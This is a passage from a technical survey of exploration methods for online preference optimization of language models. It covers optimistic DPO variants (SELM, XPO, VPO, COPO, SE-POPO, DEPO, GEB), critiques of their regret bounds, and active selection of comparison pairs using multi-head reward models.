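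The anchoring term in step 3 is meant to stabilize the update, so one would expect it to help the method tolerate large steps. These comparisons change the anchoring term and the explorer together, so the explorer's share of the gain is unknown. INPO's result at the default step size also shows how pessimistic the worst case is. With the KL coefficient of 0.0025 used there, the exponential in the lower bound is e^100, yet three rounds without any explorer raised the win rate by 19 points.

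## How do optimistic versions of preference optimization work?

Using an exploring agent requires training a second policy, or at least sampling in a second way. Another group of methods trains a single policy and adds an exploration bonus, with weight κ, to its DPO loss.

### The reward inside a DPO policy

DPO fits the policy to the recorded choices by minimizing

L_DPO(π) = −Σ log σ(β log[π(y₊ | x)/π_ref(y₊ | x)] − β log[π(y₋ | x)/π_ref(y₋ | x)]).

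The implicit reward of a response, β log(π/π_ref), is positive if the policy gives it more often than the reference policy does, and negative if less often. Suppose again that π_ref gives the responses A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.35 and 0.05, and that β = 0.2. If training raises C to 20% and reduces A and B in proportion, C's implicit reward is 0.28, and A and B each have an implicit reward of −0.03. The predicted probability that an annotator prefers C to A is then 58%, and minimizing the loss fits such predictions to annotators' actual choices.

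If nobody has compared C with anything, the loss contains no term that pulls its implicit reward up or down.

### From the highest achievable value to a term on the policy

Optimism in the linear model adds a multiple of Γ to each reward, but a neural network has no formula for Γ. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, avoid the problem by changing how they fit the reward. For any candidate reward r, let J*(r) be the highest value of J that any policy could reach if r were true. They then look for the reward that minimizes

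L(r) − κ · J*(r).

The objective favors reward functions that fit the comparisons and have a high J*, the value of the best policy under that reward function. Raising the score of a response that many comparisons cover worsens the fit, but raising the score of an untested response increases J* without affecting the fit. The method is therefore optimistic where data are sparse, without having to calculate confidence widths.

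The fit could raise J* by adding a constant to every reward, so Cen and colleagues use a calibration policy π_cal to set the rewards' zero point.

1. The exact solution for π_r, the best policy for r, implies r(x, y) − β log[π_r(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] = β log Z(x). The right-hand side is the same for every response to a prompt.
2. J*(r) is the average of the left-hand side over the responses of π_r. Since the value doesn't depend on the response, the average over any other policy's responses is the same.
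3. Choose π_cal for that average. The reward part is then zero, which leaves J*(r) = −β · E_cal[log(π_r/π_ref)], where E_cal averages over responses from π_cal.

The reward has disappeared, and only the policy remains. Dropping the part that contains only π_ref, which training can't change, gives the new loss:

L_DPO(π) + κβ · E_cal[log π(y | x)].

Searching for the most promising reward therefore means making the calibration policy's typical responses less likely, as far as the comparisons allow. If π_cal is the reference policy, J* equals β · KL(π_ref ‖ π_r), which reverses the order of the policies in the usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref).

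In the three-response example, suppose A and B have equal rewards and π_cal = π_ref. J* is 0.37 if C is 1 point better than the others but only 0.04 if C is 1 point worse, because a policy gains little from avoiding a response it rarely gave anyway. The bonus therefore favors overrating C.

How long that lasts depends on κ. Suppose κ = 10, C's reward can differ from the others by at most 1 point, and annotators who compare C with A split evenly. After 30 comparisons, the best optimistic fit still puts C a full point ahead, and the matching policy gives C 89% of the time. After 32 comparisons, the best fit gives all three the same reward, and the policy gives C only 5% of the time again. With no data and no 1-point limit, C's fitted reward would grow without bound, so the theorems below all assume bounded rewards or bounded policies.

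However, gradient training may not find the optimistic fit. The bonus has zero slope at the reference policy, and in this example equal scores are a local optimum once there are 10 or more comparisons. After a small step away from π_ref, training would return to it. Xie and colleagues warn that the bonus makes the loss non-convex, and expect optimization to get harder as β shrinks.

### Lowering the probability of reference responses

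Three methods published within weeks of each other in 2024 use this loss, with different choices of who writes the responses.

SELM (self-exploring language models) is the work of Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Exploring Language Models*. Their starting point is the highest reward that any response could have, measured relative to the reference policy's average. The same algebra leads to L_DPO plus κβ · E_ref[log π(y | x)], where the average is over responses from the reference policy. In practice they split an existing dataset of comparisons into three parts, one per round, and then:

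1. The current model writes one new response to each prompt.
2. A small ranking model orders the new response and the two old ones, and only the best and the worst stay as a pair.
3. Training minimizes the loss above, with the new response as the sample from the reference policy.
4. The trained model becomes the reference policy for the next round.

If a new response ranks in the middle, it is dropped and the preference pair stays the same. That prompt then adds no new preference data in that round, although the bonus still lowers the probability of the new response.

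If the score of each response is a free parameter, the bonus pushes the score of y in proportion to π(y | x) − π_ref(y | x), raising responses that the policy already gives more often than the reference policy does and lowering the others. Zhang and colleagues describe this as steering the model toward responses with high implicit reward. The bonus also amplifies any changes the comparisons have started, including errors. With a single sampled response per prompt, the push is cruder. If the sample is A, the bonus lowers A, and the freed probability goes to B and C in the ratio 7 to 1, the same ratio in which the policy already gives them.

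The bonus adds almost no computation, because training needs only the log-probability of one response that the model has already written. Zhang and colleagues included β in the weight of the bonus and tried values from 0.0001 to 0.005. They chose 0.001 for one base model and 0.0001 for the other. On the first model, training with 0.0001 behaved almost like plain DPO.

Their theorem gives a regret bound that grows like √T, but for a different algorithm, which compares a response from the latest policy with one from the reference policy. The bound also contains a factor exp(L), where L is the largest allowed value of |log(π/π_ref)|. For rewards between 0 and 1, the lemma of Wu and colleagues allows that value to reach 1/β, so the guarantee, read literally, has the same exponential in 1/β that makes the bound for passive sampling useless at small β.

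XPO, the method of Xie and colleagues, removes that factor. Its loss after t comparisons is

L_DPO(π) + κ · Σᵢ log π(ỹᵢ | xᵢ), for i = 1 to t,

where ỹᵢ is the response that the reference policy wrote for comparison i. The current policy writes the other response. Compared with DPO, this is a one-line change to the code, and the log-probabilities in the sum are ones that DPO computes anyway.

The proof shows why the two responses come from these two policies. Let e(y) = β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] − r*(x, y) be the error of the policy's implicit reward. The identity from step 1 above, applied to the best policy π*, gives

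J(π*) − J(π) = β · E_ref[log π − log π*] + (E_π[e] − E_ref[e]).

The bonus pushes down the first part. The second part is the average error in the reward difference between a response from π and one from π_ref, the kind of pair annotators compare. A policy with a large shortfall must therefore either overrate the reference responses, which the bonus discourages, or mispredict the comparisons, which the DPO loss corrects. The identity holds for any policy in place of π_ref, so the theorem also covers other fixed opponents and even a random pick from all the policies so far.

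After T comparisons the best policy of the run falls short by at most about

(V + R) · e^(2R) · √(C_cov/T),

ignoring constants and logarithms. R is the range of the rewards, and V/β is the largest allowed value of |log(π/π_ref)|. C_cov, the coverability, describes the best possible dataset. Imagine choosing one distribution of responses to represent all candidate policies at once. C_cov is the largest factor by which any candidate exceeds that distribution on any response. In the two-response problem where passive sampling fails, C_cov is at most 2, because a distribution that gives each response half the time is never exceeded by more than that. The reference policy's own coverage can be exponentially worse.

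The factor e^(2R) remains, and the shortfall shrinks only as 1/√T, so the number of comparisons needed to reach a given shortfall grows as e^(4R), which is about 55 when the range R is 1 and about 8.9 million when R is 4. The theorem also assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the non-convex loss.

VPO (value-incentivized preference optimization) is the version derived above. Its online algorithm samples both responses from the current policy, and developers may choose any fixed calibration policy. Cen and colleagues prove that regret grows like √T for linear rewards, with a factor exp(2B + B/β), where B limits the length of the weight vector. With B = 1, that factor is 163,000 at β = 0.1 and about 4 × 10²² at β = 0.02. The factor is plausibly this large because both responses come from the current policy, which Xie and colleagues warn against at small β.

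In simulations with 10 fixed responses and β = 1, where every response is easy to find, VPO had slightly more regret than a learner without a bonus for the first hundred rounds but less in the long run. These results are averages over 50 runs.

Flipping the sign of the bonus in VPO makes the same training code pessimistic instead of optimistic. Minimizing L(r) + κ · J*(r) on a fixed dataset favors rewards under which no policy does very well. Cen and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is the best one against the worst reward that still fits the comparisons reasonably well, so it is pessimistic in the sense of the earlier sections, again without any widths. In the loss, the flipped term rewards the policy for keeping the calibration policy's responses likely.

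### Counting how often similar responses have appeared

In SELM, XPO and VPO, the past comparisons affect the bonus only indirectly, through the DPO loss that resists it. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* introduces COPO (count-based online preference optimization), which puts a record of past responses into the bonus itself:

L_DPO(π) − κ · E_π[1/√(N(x, y) + λ)].

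N(x, y) is the number of times response y to prompt x has appeared, and the average is over the policy's own responses. If every response is a separate feature, an upper confidence bound reduces to this formula, so one can read 1/√N as an uncertainty width.

Language models almost never write the same long response twice, so nearly every exact count would be 0 or 1. COPO instead uses a small network to estimate counts that similar responses share. Each time a response appears in the data, it gets a label made of random coin flips, each +1 or −1, and the network learns to predict the label from the response's features. Because the flips are random, the network's error on a response that appeared m times is lowest when it outputs the average of the m labels. This average tends to get closer to zero as m grows, and its square is 1/m on average. For a response seen four times, the squared output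 is around 1/4 and the bonus, its square root, is about 1/2. Using many coins per label makes the estimate less noisy.

The network needs little compute. It has two hidden layers of 32 and 20 units and takes the last hidden state of a frozen language model as input. The method retrains the network each round on the previous policy's responses.

The bonus pushes up responses that have appeared less often than the policy's average response, but only in proportion to the probability the policy already gives them. If C has a probability of 5%, the bonus pushes it up by a small fraction of what a novel response with a probability of 50% would get. Pairs come from the same three-way ranking as in SELM.

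A response's count can rise while its width stays the same. If annotators compared C with itself a hundred times, its count would be 200 and its bonus about 0.07, but its width relative to A would still be 1.41. Similarly, a new response that the ranking drops from the pair still counts as seen, because the counter is trained on everything the previous policy generated.

The regret guarantee covers the version with exact confidence bounds, but not the coin-flipping network or the ranking of old and new responses. If the reward is linear in d known features, and the learner collects one comparison per round and maximizes the optimistic value exactly, its regret grows roughly as d√T/γ, where γ = 1/(2 + e^B + e^(−B)) as before. This rate does not depend exponentially on 1/β, though 1/γ is exponential in the size of the rewards.

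### A bonus for winning, against an opponent that improves

XPO's factor of e^(2R) comes from the lopsided comparisons that a weak opponent produces. To avoid this, SE-POPO, from Chen and colleagues, bases its incentive on predicted wins instead of reward and periodically replaces the opponent.

Its bonus is the policy's own prediction of how often it would beat a sampler policy π_sam, which writes the second response:

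E[σ(β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] − β log[π(y′ | x)/π_ref(y′ | x)])],

with y from π and y′ from π_sam. Training maximizes κ times this quantity minus the DPO loss. The algorithm starts with the reference policy as the sampler and trains against it for a fixed number of rounds. A random pick from the policies of that interval becomes the next sampler, and the process repeats.

Suppose the reference response has a reward of 0 and the best response a reward of 6. Comparisons in the first interval barely distinguish rewards of 4 and 6, so the interval may well end with a policy around 4. Against that policy, the best response wins 88% of the time and a response with reward 5 wins 73%, a difference that is easy to detect in the next interval.

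Chen and colleagues make this precise with a lemma. If a response is at most 1 point better than the sampler's, its shortfall in reward is at most 20R times its shortfall in win probability. If it is more than 1 point better, the lemma doesn't apply, but the next sampler is substantially better than the current one. About R intervals are enough to bring the sampler close to the best response.

The resulting number of comparisons grows as d · R⁷/ε², where ε is the acceptable shortfall. For a range of 2, R⁷ is 128 and XPO's e^(4R) is about 3,000. For a range of 4, they are 16,384 and about 8.9 million. This bound requires different assumptions from XPO's. The preference probabilities themselves must be linear in d known features, the best policy must not be too far from the reference policy, and β must shrink faster than 1/√T.

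Calculating the full bonus requires fresh responses from the policy at every training step, which was too slow. Reweighting old responses instead worked very poorly. Chen and colleagues therefore dropped the first half of the bonus and kept

κ · E[σ(−β log[π(y′ | x)/π_ref(y′ | x)])], with y′ from the sampler.

The two bonuses differ by at most β/2 times a KL divergence, so the regret bound against a fixed sampler still holds when β is small. The remaining bonus is close to XPO's, since both lower the probability of the second response. But its sigmoid flattens out, so its gradient with respect to log π drops to 7% of its peak once β log(π/π_ref) has fallen to −4, while XPO's stays constant.

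Lowering the probability of recorded responses makes answers longer as a side effect. On AlpacaEval 2, the average answer length was 2,257 for DPO, 2,346 for XPO and 2,358 for SE-POPO. Chen and colleagues think the half they dropped would counteract this.

They also tested the opponent separately, using DPO without any bonus. After three rounds, the policy beat the base model 91.2% of the time when the current policy had written both responses and 89.4% when the reference policy had written one of them. This supports the argument about weak opponents, but the gap is small. It also favors the opposite choice from the analysis of XPO, in which the reference policy is needed to keep exploration going at small β. Three rounds on a well-trained base model may not produce the rare responses for which this matters.

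### Putting the uncertainty width back

DEPO (data-dependent exploration for preference optimization) returns to the width itself. The argument in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* is that a bonus without a record of past comparisons can let the policy abandon a kind of response after a few unlucky verdicts. DEPO's bonus is SE-POPO's predicted win rate with a radius b added inside the sigmoid:

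E[σ(β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] − β log[π(y′ | x)/π_ref(y′ | x)] + b(x, y, y′))].

The radius is a multiple of Γ for the pair, which makes the sigmoid an upper confidence bound on the probability that y beats y′.

DEPO computes features by running each response through a frozen copy of the reference model, averaging the last-layer hidden states over the response, and compressing the result to 512 numbers with a fixed random projection. Each comparison changes the matrix Σ by a single product zzᵀ, so a standard formula can update its inverse directly. This takes on the order of 512², or 262,000, multiplications, compared with about 134 million to invert the matrix from scratch. The update requires very little computation compared with training an 8-billion-parameter model.

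The theoretical multiplier for Γ is awkward to calculate, so DEPO instead uses 0.02 divided by the median width of past pairs. A typical pair then has a radius of about 0.02, and a pair ten times as wide has a radius of about 0.2.

Like SE-POPO, DEPO avoids fresh sampling during training. Its practical loss evaluates the bonus on recorded pairs and keeps only the second response:

κ · Σᵢ σ(β log[π(yᵢ′ | xᵢ)/π_ref(yᵢ′ | xᵢ)] + bᵢ).

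The radii bᵢ are now fixed numbers that don't depend on the policy, so the policy can't increase the bonus by moving toward uncertain responses. The radius matters only through the slope of the sigmoid, which is steepest at zero. For a response as likely as under the reference policy, increasing the radius from 0.02 to 0.2 makes the push about 1% weaker. If training has lowered the response's probability until β log(π/π_ref) = −1, the same increase makes the push about 8% stronger. This is the intended effect, since it helps bring back responses the policy has abandoned, but it is small.

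The sign in DEPO's practical loss is also puzzling, because dropping the first response from the full bonus should leave a minus sign in front of β, as in SE-POPO. As printed, the loss raises the probability of the second response. By default, the current policy generates both responses, so the bonus would reinforce what the policy already tends to generate. If the sign is a misprint, the practical method is the same as SE-POPO's except for a small offset inside the sigmoid.

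A test of which policy to use as the opponent had a similar outcome to the one for SE-POPO. Drawing both responses from the current policy gave a win rate of 92.5% after three rounds, compared with 91.7% for pairing the previous policy with the reference policy.

DEPO's theorem applies to the version with the full confidence radius. It bounds the total shortfall in win probability against the sampler over T rounds by about e^(O(B)) · d√T, plus a term for the number of candidate rewards. The bound therefore grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, B, a dependence that SE-POPO had removed.

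A second bound is meant to show that the method adapts to easier problems. It assumes that every round's pairs cover every direction of the feature space with strength at least g, and it replaces d√T with √d · (√(T/g) + 1/g²). But DEPO also assumes that feature differences have length at most 1. Such differences can't cover all d directions with strength more than 1/d each, so g is at most 1/d. That makes √d · √(T/g) at least d√T, so the second bound is never better than the first. The condition is also strange for a theory of exploration, because it assumes that the sampled pairs are already varied.

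### The methods side by side

The theorems for XPO and VPO cover the training losses those papers propose, and Chen and colleagues extend their fixed-sampler bound to the bonus that takes less compute. For SELM, COPO and DEPO, the method analyzed in the proof differs from the one used in training. In the last column, R is the range of the rewards and B is the limit on the weight vector.

| Method | What stands in for uncertainty | Where the second response comes from | What the authors prove |
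|---|---|---|---|
| SELM | Probability under the reference policy | Best and worst of one new and two old responses (theory: reference policy) | Regret grows like √T, with a factor exponential in the largest log(π/π_ref) |
| XPO | Probability under the reference policy | Reference policy | Shortfall shrinks like 1/√T, with e^(2R) but no exponential in 1/β |
| VPO | Probability under a calibration policy | Current policy | Regret grows like √T, with exp(2B + B/β) |
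| COPO | Estimated counts of similar responses | Same ranking as SELM | Regret grows like √T, for exact confidence bounds in a linear model |
| SE-POPO | Predicted chance of beating the sampler | Sampler that improves at intervals | Comparisons needed grow as R⁷ |
| DEPO | Width from past feature differences | Current policy by default | Shortfall in win probability grows like √T, with a factor exponential in B |

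## Do exploration bonuses lead the policy to uncertain responses?

The usual argument for exploration bonuses, as Chen and colleagues summarize it, is that they overestimate uncertain rewards, so the policy tries uncertain responses. Two theoretical papers dispute this. Li and colleagues argue that the bonus in its textbook form has no effect, or even favors familiar responses. Li and Yan accept that the bonus inflates uncertain rewards, but prove that the pairs sent to annotators can leave the uncertainty unchanged.

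### How the bonus can cancel out

The theory behind these methods adds κ times J*(r), the highest achievable value under r, to the reward-fitting objective. Li and colleagues work out how this term carries over to DPO.

1. The KL-penalized problem has an exact solution. Putting it into J gives J*(r) = β log E_ref[exp(r/β)], where E_ref averages over the reference policy's responses.
2. DPO replaces r with the implicit reward β log(π/π_ref), which turns exp(r/β) into π/π_ref.
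3. The average of π/π_ref over the reference policy's responses is the sum of all of π's probabilities. That sum is 1 for every policy, and its logarithm is 0.

Only the plain DPO loss remains, so training with or without the bonus leads to the same policies. In the three-response example, raising the probability of C from 5% to 20% makes the ratio π/π_ref equal to 4 for C and about 0.84 for A and B. The average of this ratio under π_ref is 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.84 ≈ 1.

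Whether the bonus cancels depends on where the rewards' zero point is set. Comparisons can't determine the constant c(x), and any increase in it raises J*(r) by the same amount. Step 2 implicitly chooses c(x) so that J* is zero. VPO instead sets the calibration policy's average reward to zero, and SELM subtracts the reference policy's average reward, so a bonus remains in both. The proof therefore rules out a bonus from κ · J*(r) alone, but not from derivations that fix a zero point first.

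### Other ways of measuring distance from the reference

The KL divergence isn't the only possible penalty. As *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* notes, some alternatives seem to reduce over-optimization. Li and colleagues study the family E_ref[f(u)], with u = π/π_ref and

f(u) = (u^α − αu − (1 − α)) / (α(α − 1)).

Here α → 1 gives the usual penalty KL(π ‖ π_ref), α → 0 gives the forward KL divergence KL(π_ref ‖ π), and α = 1/2 gives the Hellinger distance.

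To judge a bonus, they look at its derivative with respect to π(y | x), which one can think of as the push on response y. Their optimism condition requires the push to weaken as a response becomes more familiar:

∂/∂π_s (∂ bonus/∂π) < 0,

where π_s combines all the policies that have generated data so far. Nobody can compute π_s for a language model, so they substitute the reference policy.

For this family, the push from the theoretical bonus is proportional to (π_ref/π)^(1−α). The table shows this push for a policy that gives A, B and C a third of the time each. Only differences within a row matter, because the probabilities must sum to one.

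| Bonus | Push on A (π_ref = 0.6) | Push on B (0.35) | Push on C (0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory, usual KL | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Theory, Hellinger | 1.34 | 1.02 | 0.39 |
| Theory, forward KL | 1.80 | 1.05 | 0.15 |
| Loss used by SELM and XPO | −1.80 | −1.05 | −0.15 |

With the forward KL divergence, A gets twelve times the push of C, which is the opposite of exploration. The bonus in that row, −KL(π_ref ‖ π), is highest when the policy equals the reference policy. Flipping the sign of this same term makes VPO pessimistic.

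Li and colleagues then claim that the bonus pulls the policy back to the reference for any divergence where u · f″(u) is monotone, but this is true for only some of those divergences. Their proof finds the bonus's only stationary point but doesn't check whether it is a maximum or a minimum. It is a maximum when u · f″(u) decreases, as it does for the Hellinger distance. For the Pearson chi-squared divergence, which they also list, f(u) = (u − 1)² and u · f″(u) increases. The bonus is then E_ref[u²] − 1, which is lowest at the reference policy. Its pushes on A, B and C in the example are 1.1, 1.9 and 13.3, so it favors the rare response and satisfies the optimism condition.

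### The corrected bonus

The General Exploratory Bonus (GEB) of Li and colleagues keeps the form max J but changes the reward inside it.

1. Replace r with an adjusted reward that also depends on π_ref, to offset the pull of the divergence penalty.
2. Solve the inner maximization exactly. The adjusted reward then enters only through a positive function u(x, y), which developers may choose. (This u takes the place of the ratio π/π_ref.)
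3. Drop the normalizing factor, which leaves β · E_ref[u · f′(u) − f(u)].
4. Choose a u that depends only on π, falls as π rises, and stays above α. The bonus then satisfies the optimism condition for every α from 0 to 1.

Under the usual KL penalty, step 3 reduces to β · E_ref[u], apart from a constant. Li and colleagues prove that dropping the normalizer doesn't change which policies maximize the bonus, but their proof covers only the bonus. Once the DPO loss is added, dropping the normalizer amounts to using a different κ for each prompt.

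Their paper also contains the best reply to their own criticism. In practice, SELM and XPO maximize −κβ · E_ref[log π], which is GEB with u = 1 − log π. In the last row of the table above, all three pushes are negative, but C's is the weakest, so C gains relative to A. Li and colleagues count VPO's practical loss as another special case, and conclude that the losses people train with are optimistic even though the general theory is not. For VPO, this depends on the calibration policy, because the push is −π_cal/π. It reflects which responses the reference policy tends to produce only if π_cal tends to produce the same ones.

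GEB therefore mainly adds a method for divergences other than KL. The SELM and XPO derivations don't extend to them, because SELM's requires J* to vanish after the substitution and XPO's depends on the logarithm in the KL divergence.

### What the condition leaves out

When the policy π gives two responses equally often, the optimism condition requires the bonus to favor the one that the reference policy π_ref gives less often. But training usually starts at the reference policy, where a response that is rare under π_ref is equally rare under π. The table shows the pushes on A, B and C in both situations for the practical loss and for the three GEB versions that Li and colleagues propose under KL.

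| Quantity averaged over the reference policy's responses | Policy gives a third each | Policy equals the reference |
|---|---|---|
| −log π (SELM, XPO) | −1.80, −1.05, −0.15 | −1, −1, −1 |
| −π | −0.60, −0.35, −0.05 | −0.60, −0.35, −0.05 |
| arctanh(1 − π) | −1.08, −0.63, −0.09 | −0.71, −0.61, −0.51 |
| 1/π | −5.4, −3.2, −0.45 | −1.7, −2.9, −20 |

All four bonuses satisfy the condition, but that doesn't guarantee that training will start by exploring. At the reference policy, the SELM and XPO bonus has no effect, two of the GEB versions favor C, and the version with 1/π pushes C down hardest. That version favors C over A only when C is at least 29% as likely as A, and under the reference policy C is 8% as likely.

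A larger gap comes from substituting π_ref for π_s, which treats responses that are rare under the reference policy as uncertain. Suppose annotators have compared C with A a thousand times and C has lost nearly every time. Its reward is now well known, but π_ref still produces C 5% of the time, so the bonus favors it exactly as before and only the DPO loss counteracts the bonus. The bonus also favors an unusual wording of a familiar answer such as A, which π_ref may produce once in a million samples, even though its features are almost the same as A's and its uncertainty width is close to zero.

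Li and colleagues compute the bonus only on rejected responses, so that training doesn't lower the probability of preferred ones. They justify this by saying that rejected responses lie in low-probability regions. But a rejected response isn't necessarily rare. Even if it were, the bonus would make it rarer, because it lowers the probability of the responses it is computed on.

### Two uncertain responses compared with each other

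Li and Yan next consider how pairs are chosen. Their setting has no prompts, only one fixed list of responses with rewards between 0 and a maximum R. In their first example, which follows VPO, both responses in a pair come from the current policy, and a fixed calibration policy sets the zero point.

There is one good response with reward 1 and two bad ones with reward 0. The reference policy produces each response a third of the time. The calibration policy produces the good response more than half the time, and in the simplest case it produces only that response.

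1. The first policy is uniform, so with probability 4/9 the first pair doesn't include the good response.
2. The data then concern only the difference between the two bad responses. The good one could still have any reward.
3. The optimistic fit looks for the reward function under which some policy beats the calibration policy by the widest margin. That function gives the good response a reward of 0 and at least one bad response the maximum, R.
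4. The next policy gives the good response with probability at most 1/(2 + exp(R/β)). For R = 1 and β = 0.2, that is 0.7%.
5. The next pair therefore almost certainly contains only bad responses, and the learner is back at step 2.

The optimism in step 3 is justified because we don't know how the bad responses compare with the good one. Comparing bad responses with each other can't resolve this uncertainty. That requires a comparison with the good response, which the policy has almost stopped generating.

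Li and Yan prove that if R/β is at least 3, then with probability at least 4/(9e), about 16%, every policy after the first falls short of the best policy by at least 1/2 until round exp(R/β)/2. The result holds for every bonus weight κ, so tuning κ doesn't help. With R = 1, exp(R/β)/2 is about 74 rounds at β = 0.2, 11,000 at β = 0.1 and 2.6 × 10²¹ at β = 0.02.

The shortfall can exceed 1/2. At β = 0.2, once the two bad responses look equal, the policy has a KL-penalized value of −0.07, compared with 0.33 for the reference policy and 0.78 for the best policy. Optimism has therefore made the policy worse than the reference policy it started from. In Xie and colleagues' two-response problem, the reference policy hardly ever gave the better response, but here it gives the good response a third of the time and the bonus makes that response rare.

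The result doesn't cover using the uniform reference policy as the calibration policy, which is a natural choice, but a similar failure can occur in that case. If the first comparison is between the two bad responses, the most optimistic fit gives the winner a reward of 1 and the other two responses 0, for any κ. At β = 0.2, the next policy then produces the winner 98.7% of the time, so the winner is mostly compared with itself.

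### A fixed opponent that always loses

An obvious fix is to draw one response from the current policy and the other from the calibration policy, so that annotators judge the difference the bonus is about. Li and Yan interpret XPO and the theoretical version of SELM as doing this, with the reference policy as the calibration policy. Their second example shows how this approach can fail.

A weak response has reward 0, the best has reward R, and the runner-up has R − 2. The reference policy gives the best response and the runner-up with probability 1/M each, and otherwise gives the weak one. M is at least 4 and measures how poorly the reference policy matches human preferences.

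With R = 6 and M = 200, the reference policy writes the weak response 99% of the time. The best response beats the weak one in 99.75% of comparisons, and the runner-up beats it in 98.2%. As long as neither has lost a comparison, the fit that is both most likely and most optimistic gives each of them a reward of 6. At β = 0.2, the trained policy then writes each about half the time and falls 0.86 short of the best policy.

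For β of at most 1 and M of at most exp(R/β), Li and Yan prove that with probability at least 1/64, every policy after the first falls short by at least 0.01 until round M or round exp(R)/2, whichever comes first. In the example, that is round 200. The probability that both all 200 reference responses are the weak one and it never wins is about 1.7%.

This guarantee is much weaker than the one for the first example, because the learner is trapped only after an unlucky run without upsets. Suppose annotators compare the best response with the weak one 100 times, and do the same for the runner-up. The best response then has fewer losses than the runner-up about 76% of the time, so most learners would rank the two correctly. Five direct comparisons between them would produce the right majority 98.6% of the time. Comparing against a weak response therefore wastes most of the labels even when it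 doesn't trap the learner.

In XPO's guarantee, the number of comparisons grows as e^(4R). The example shows that some exponential dependence on the reward range is unavoidable with a fixed, weak opponent, although the true exponent could be smaller. The example needs a reward range of at least 2, so it can't arise if rewards lie between 0 and 1. It also doesn't describe SELM as its developers run it, because they replace the reference policy after every round.

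### Moving the zero point with the policy

Li and Yan's remedy lets the calibration policy change. Round t works as follows.

1. The previous policy π_(t−1) and the current policy π_t write one response each, and an annotator compares them.
2. The learner fits a reward by maximizing the log-likelihood plus κ_t · J*, with the average reward of π_t set to zero.
3. The next policy, π_(t+1), is the exact KL-penalized solution for that reward.

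In the next round, annotators compare responses from π_(t+1) and π_t. The new policy has the largest predicted gain over the old one, and these comparisons test that prediction directly.

In the first example, suppose the current policy writes only the two bad responses. Setting *its* average reward to zero reverses the optimistic fit, which now gives the good response the maximum reward. At β = 0.2, the next policy writes the good response about 99% of the time, and annotators compare it with a bad one. In the second example, once the policy splits its responses between the best and the second-best, about half of the next pairs compare those two.

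The regret proof rests on the same match between promise and test. The shortfall of π_t is at most the sum of two terms:

- how much better the optimistic reward fits the data than the true reward does, divided by κ_t
- the error in the optimistic reward difference between π_t and π_(t−1)

The second term concerns the pair that annotators see, so a large error soon shows up as wrong predictions. Pairs in which one response is much worse still provide little information, but they become rare because the policy tends to stop writing the worse response, unless the reference policy strongly favors that response.

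To control that exception, Li and Yan assume that whenever one response is better than another by at least some gap log τ, the reference policy gives it at least 1/M times as often as the worse one. With A possible responses, regret over T rounds is then at most

(τ + M^β · T^((β+1)/(β+2))) × a polynomial in A, R and log T.

| β | Exponent of T | M^β for M = 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.505 | 1.3 |
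| 0.1 | 0.524 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 1,000,000 |

A small β helps here, whereas it made the bounds for passive sampling and VPO useless. As the penalty weakens, a poor reference policy matters less and the rate approaches the usual √T.

The guarantee covers only the setting without prompts, a limitation Li and Yan acknowledge. Its polynomial factor also includes A³, where A is the number of possible responses. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁹⁴ possible responses of twenty tokens, so the bound is too loose to be useful unless responses share features.

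Li and Yan conjecture that any method without exponential factors must have a rate slower than √T. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* gives some evidence against this. Its optimistic algorithm also compares the current policy with the previous one, measures uncertainty relative to the current policy, and allows prompts. Under the KL penalty, its regret grows as (d/β) · log T, where d is the eluder dimension, with no factor exponential in 1/β. However, it assumes rewards between 0 and 1, so lopsided comparisons can't occur, and the conjecture may still hold for larger rewards. The algorithm also has to solve for an explicit uncertainty width in every round, which exploration bonuses were meant to avoid.

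## Can informative pairs be picked directly from the policy's samples?

An exploration bonus changes what the policy writes, in the hope that the resulting comparisons will be useful. Developers can instead choose informative pairs from the policy's ordinary responses. Sampling a response takes little computation, while comparing two takes an annotator's time, so developers can sample many responses to a prompt and have an annotator compare only the pair whose outcome the reward model is least able to predict. The policy still trains on the reward estimate without a bonus, so exploration comes only from the choice of pairs.

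### A reward model with ten heads

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, reported the first large savings from this approach with a language model. They kept the language model, Gemini Nano, fixed and had it write 100 candidate responses to each prompt. Only a small reward model learned from the comparisons. A second reward model, built on the much larger Gemini Pro, simulated the annotators. To measure progress, they had the learned reward model pick the best of 100 new responses and calculated how often the simulated annotator would prefer that pick to a single response from Gemini Nano.

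Picking pairs by uncertainty requires a reward model that can represent uncertainty. They used an epistemic neural network, which takes an extra input z and gives a different plausible reward function for each value of z. ("Epistemic" refers to uncertainty from missing data, as opposed to noise in the annotators' verdicts.) Gemini Nano turns a prompt and response into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes them. Ten small networks, called heads, each turn that embedding into a score, and z selects the head. The heads start from different random weights, and a penalty keeps each one near its starting weights. If the training data includes many comparisons relevant to a response, the ten scores become similar. Otherwise they still differ because of the random starting weights. Using more than ten heads made little difference.

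A single verdict can't show whether such a model separates ignorance from noise. Suppose two reward models both predict that a response wins 50% of the time. In the first, every head predicts 50%. In the second, half the heads predict 90% and the other half 10%. If two annotators judge the pair, the first model implies that they agree half the time, and the second that they agree 82% of the time. When Dwaracherla and colleagues tested their reward models, the ten-headed model predicted single verdicts about as well as an ordinary one, and repeated verdicts much better.

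Like the earlier ensembles, the heads can share errors because they all learn from the same labels. They also share one embedding, and if it is nearly the same for two responses, no head can distinguish them. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty-aware reward models, finds that the choice of initial model also matters. Most earlier work started from a generic pretrained model and would probably have done better with one already tuned to score responses.

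### Four rules for choosing the pair

Dwaracherla and colleagues compared four rules.

- Passive sampling takes two different responses at random.
- Boltzmann exploration needs only a single score per response and favors the highest scores.
- Infomax has every head predict the probability that one response beats the other, for every possible pair. It then takes the pair for which these predictions vary most.
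- Double Thompson sampling draws a head at random and takes the response that this head scores highest. It then draws another head and does the same, trying again if the two responses coincide.

Under double Thompson sampling, a response's chance of being selected depends on how many heads rank it first. A response that no head ranks first almost never gets a label, even if its score is very uncertain.

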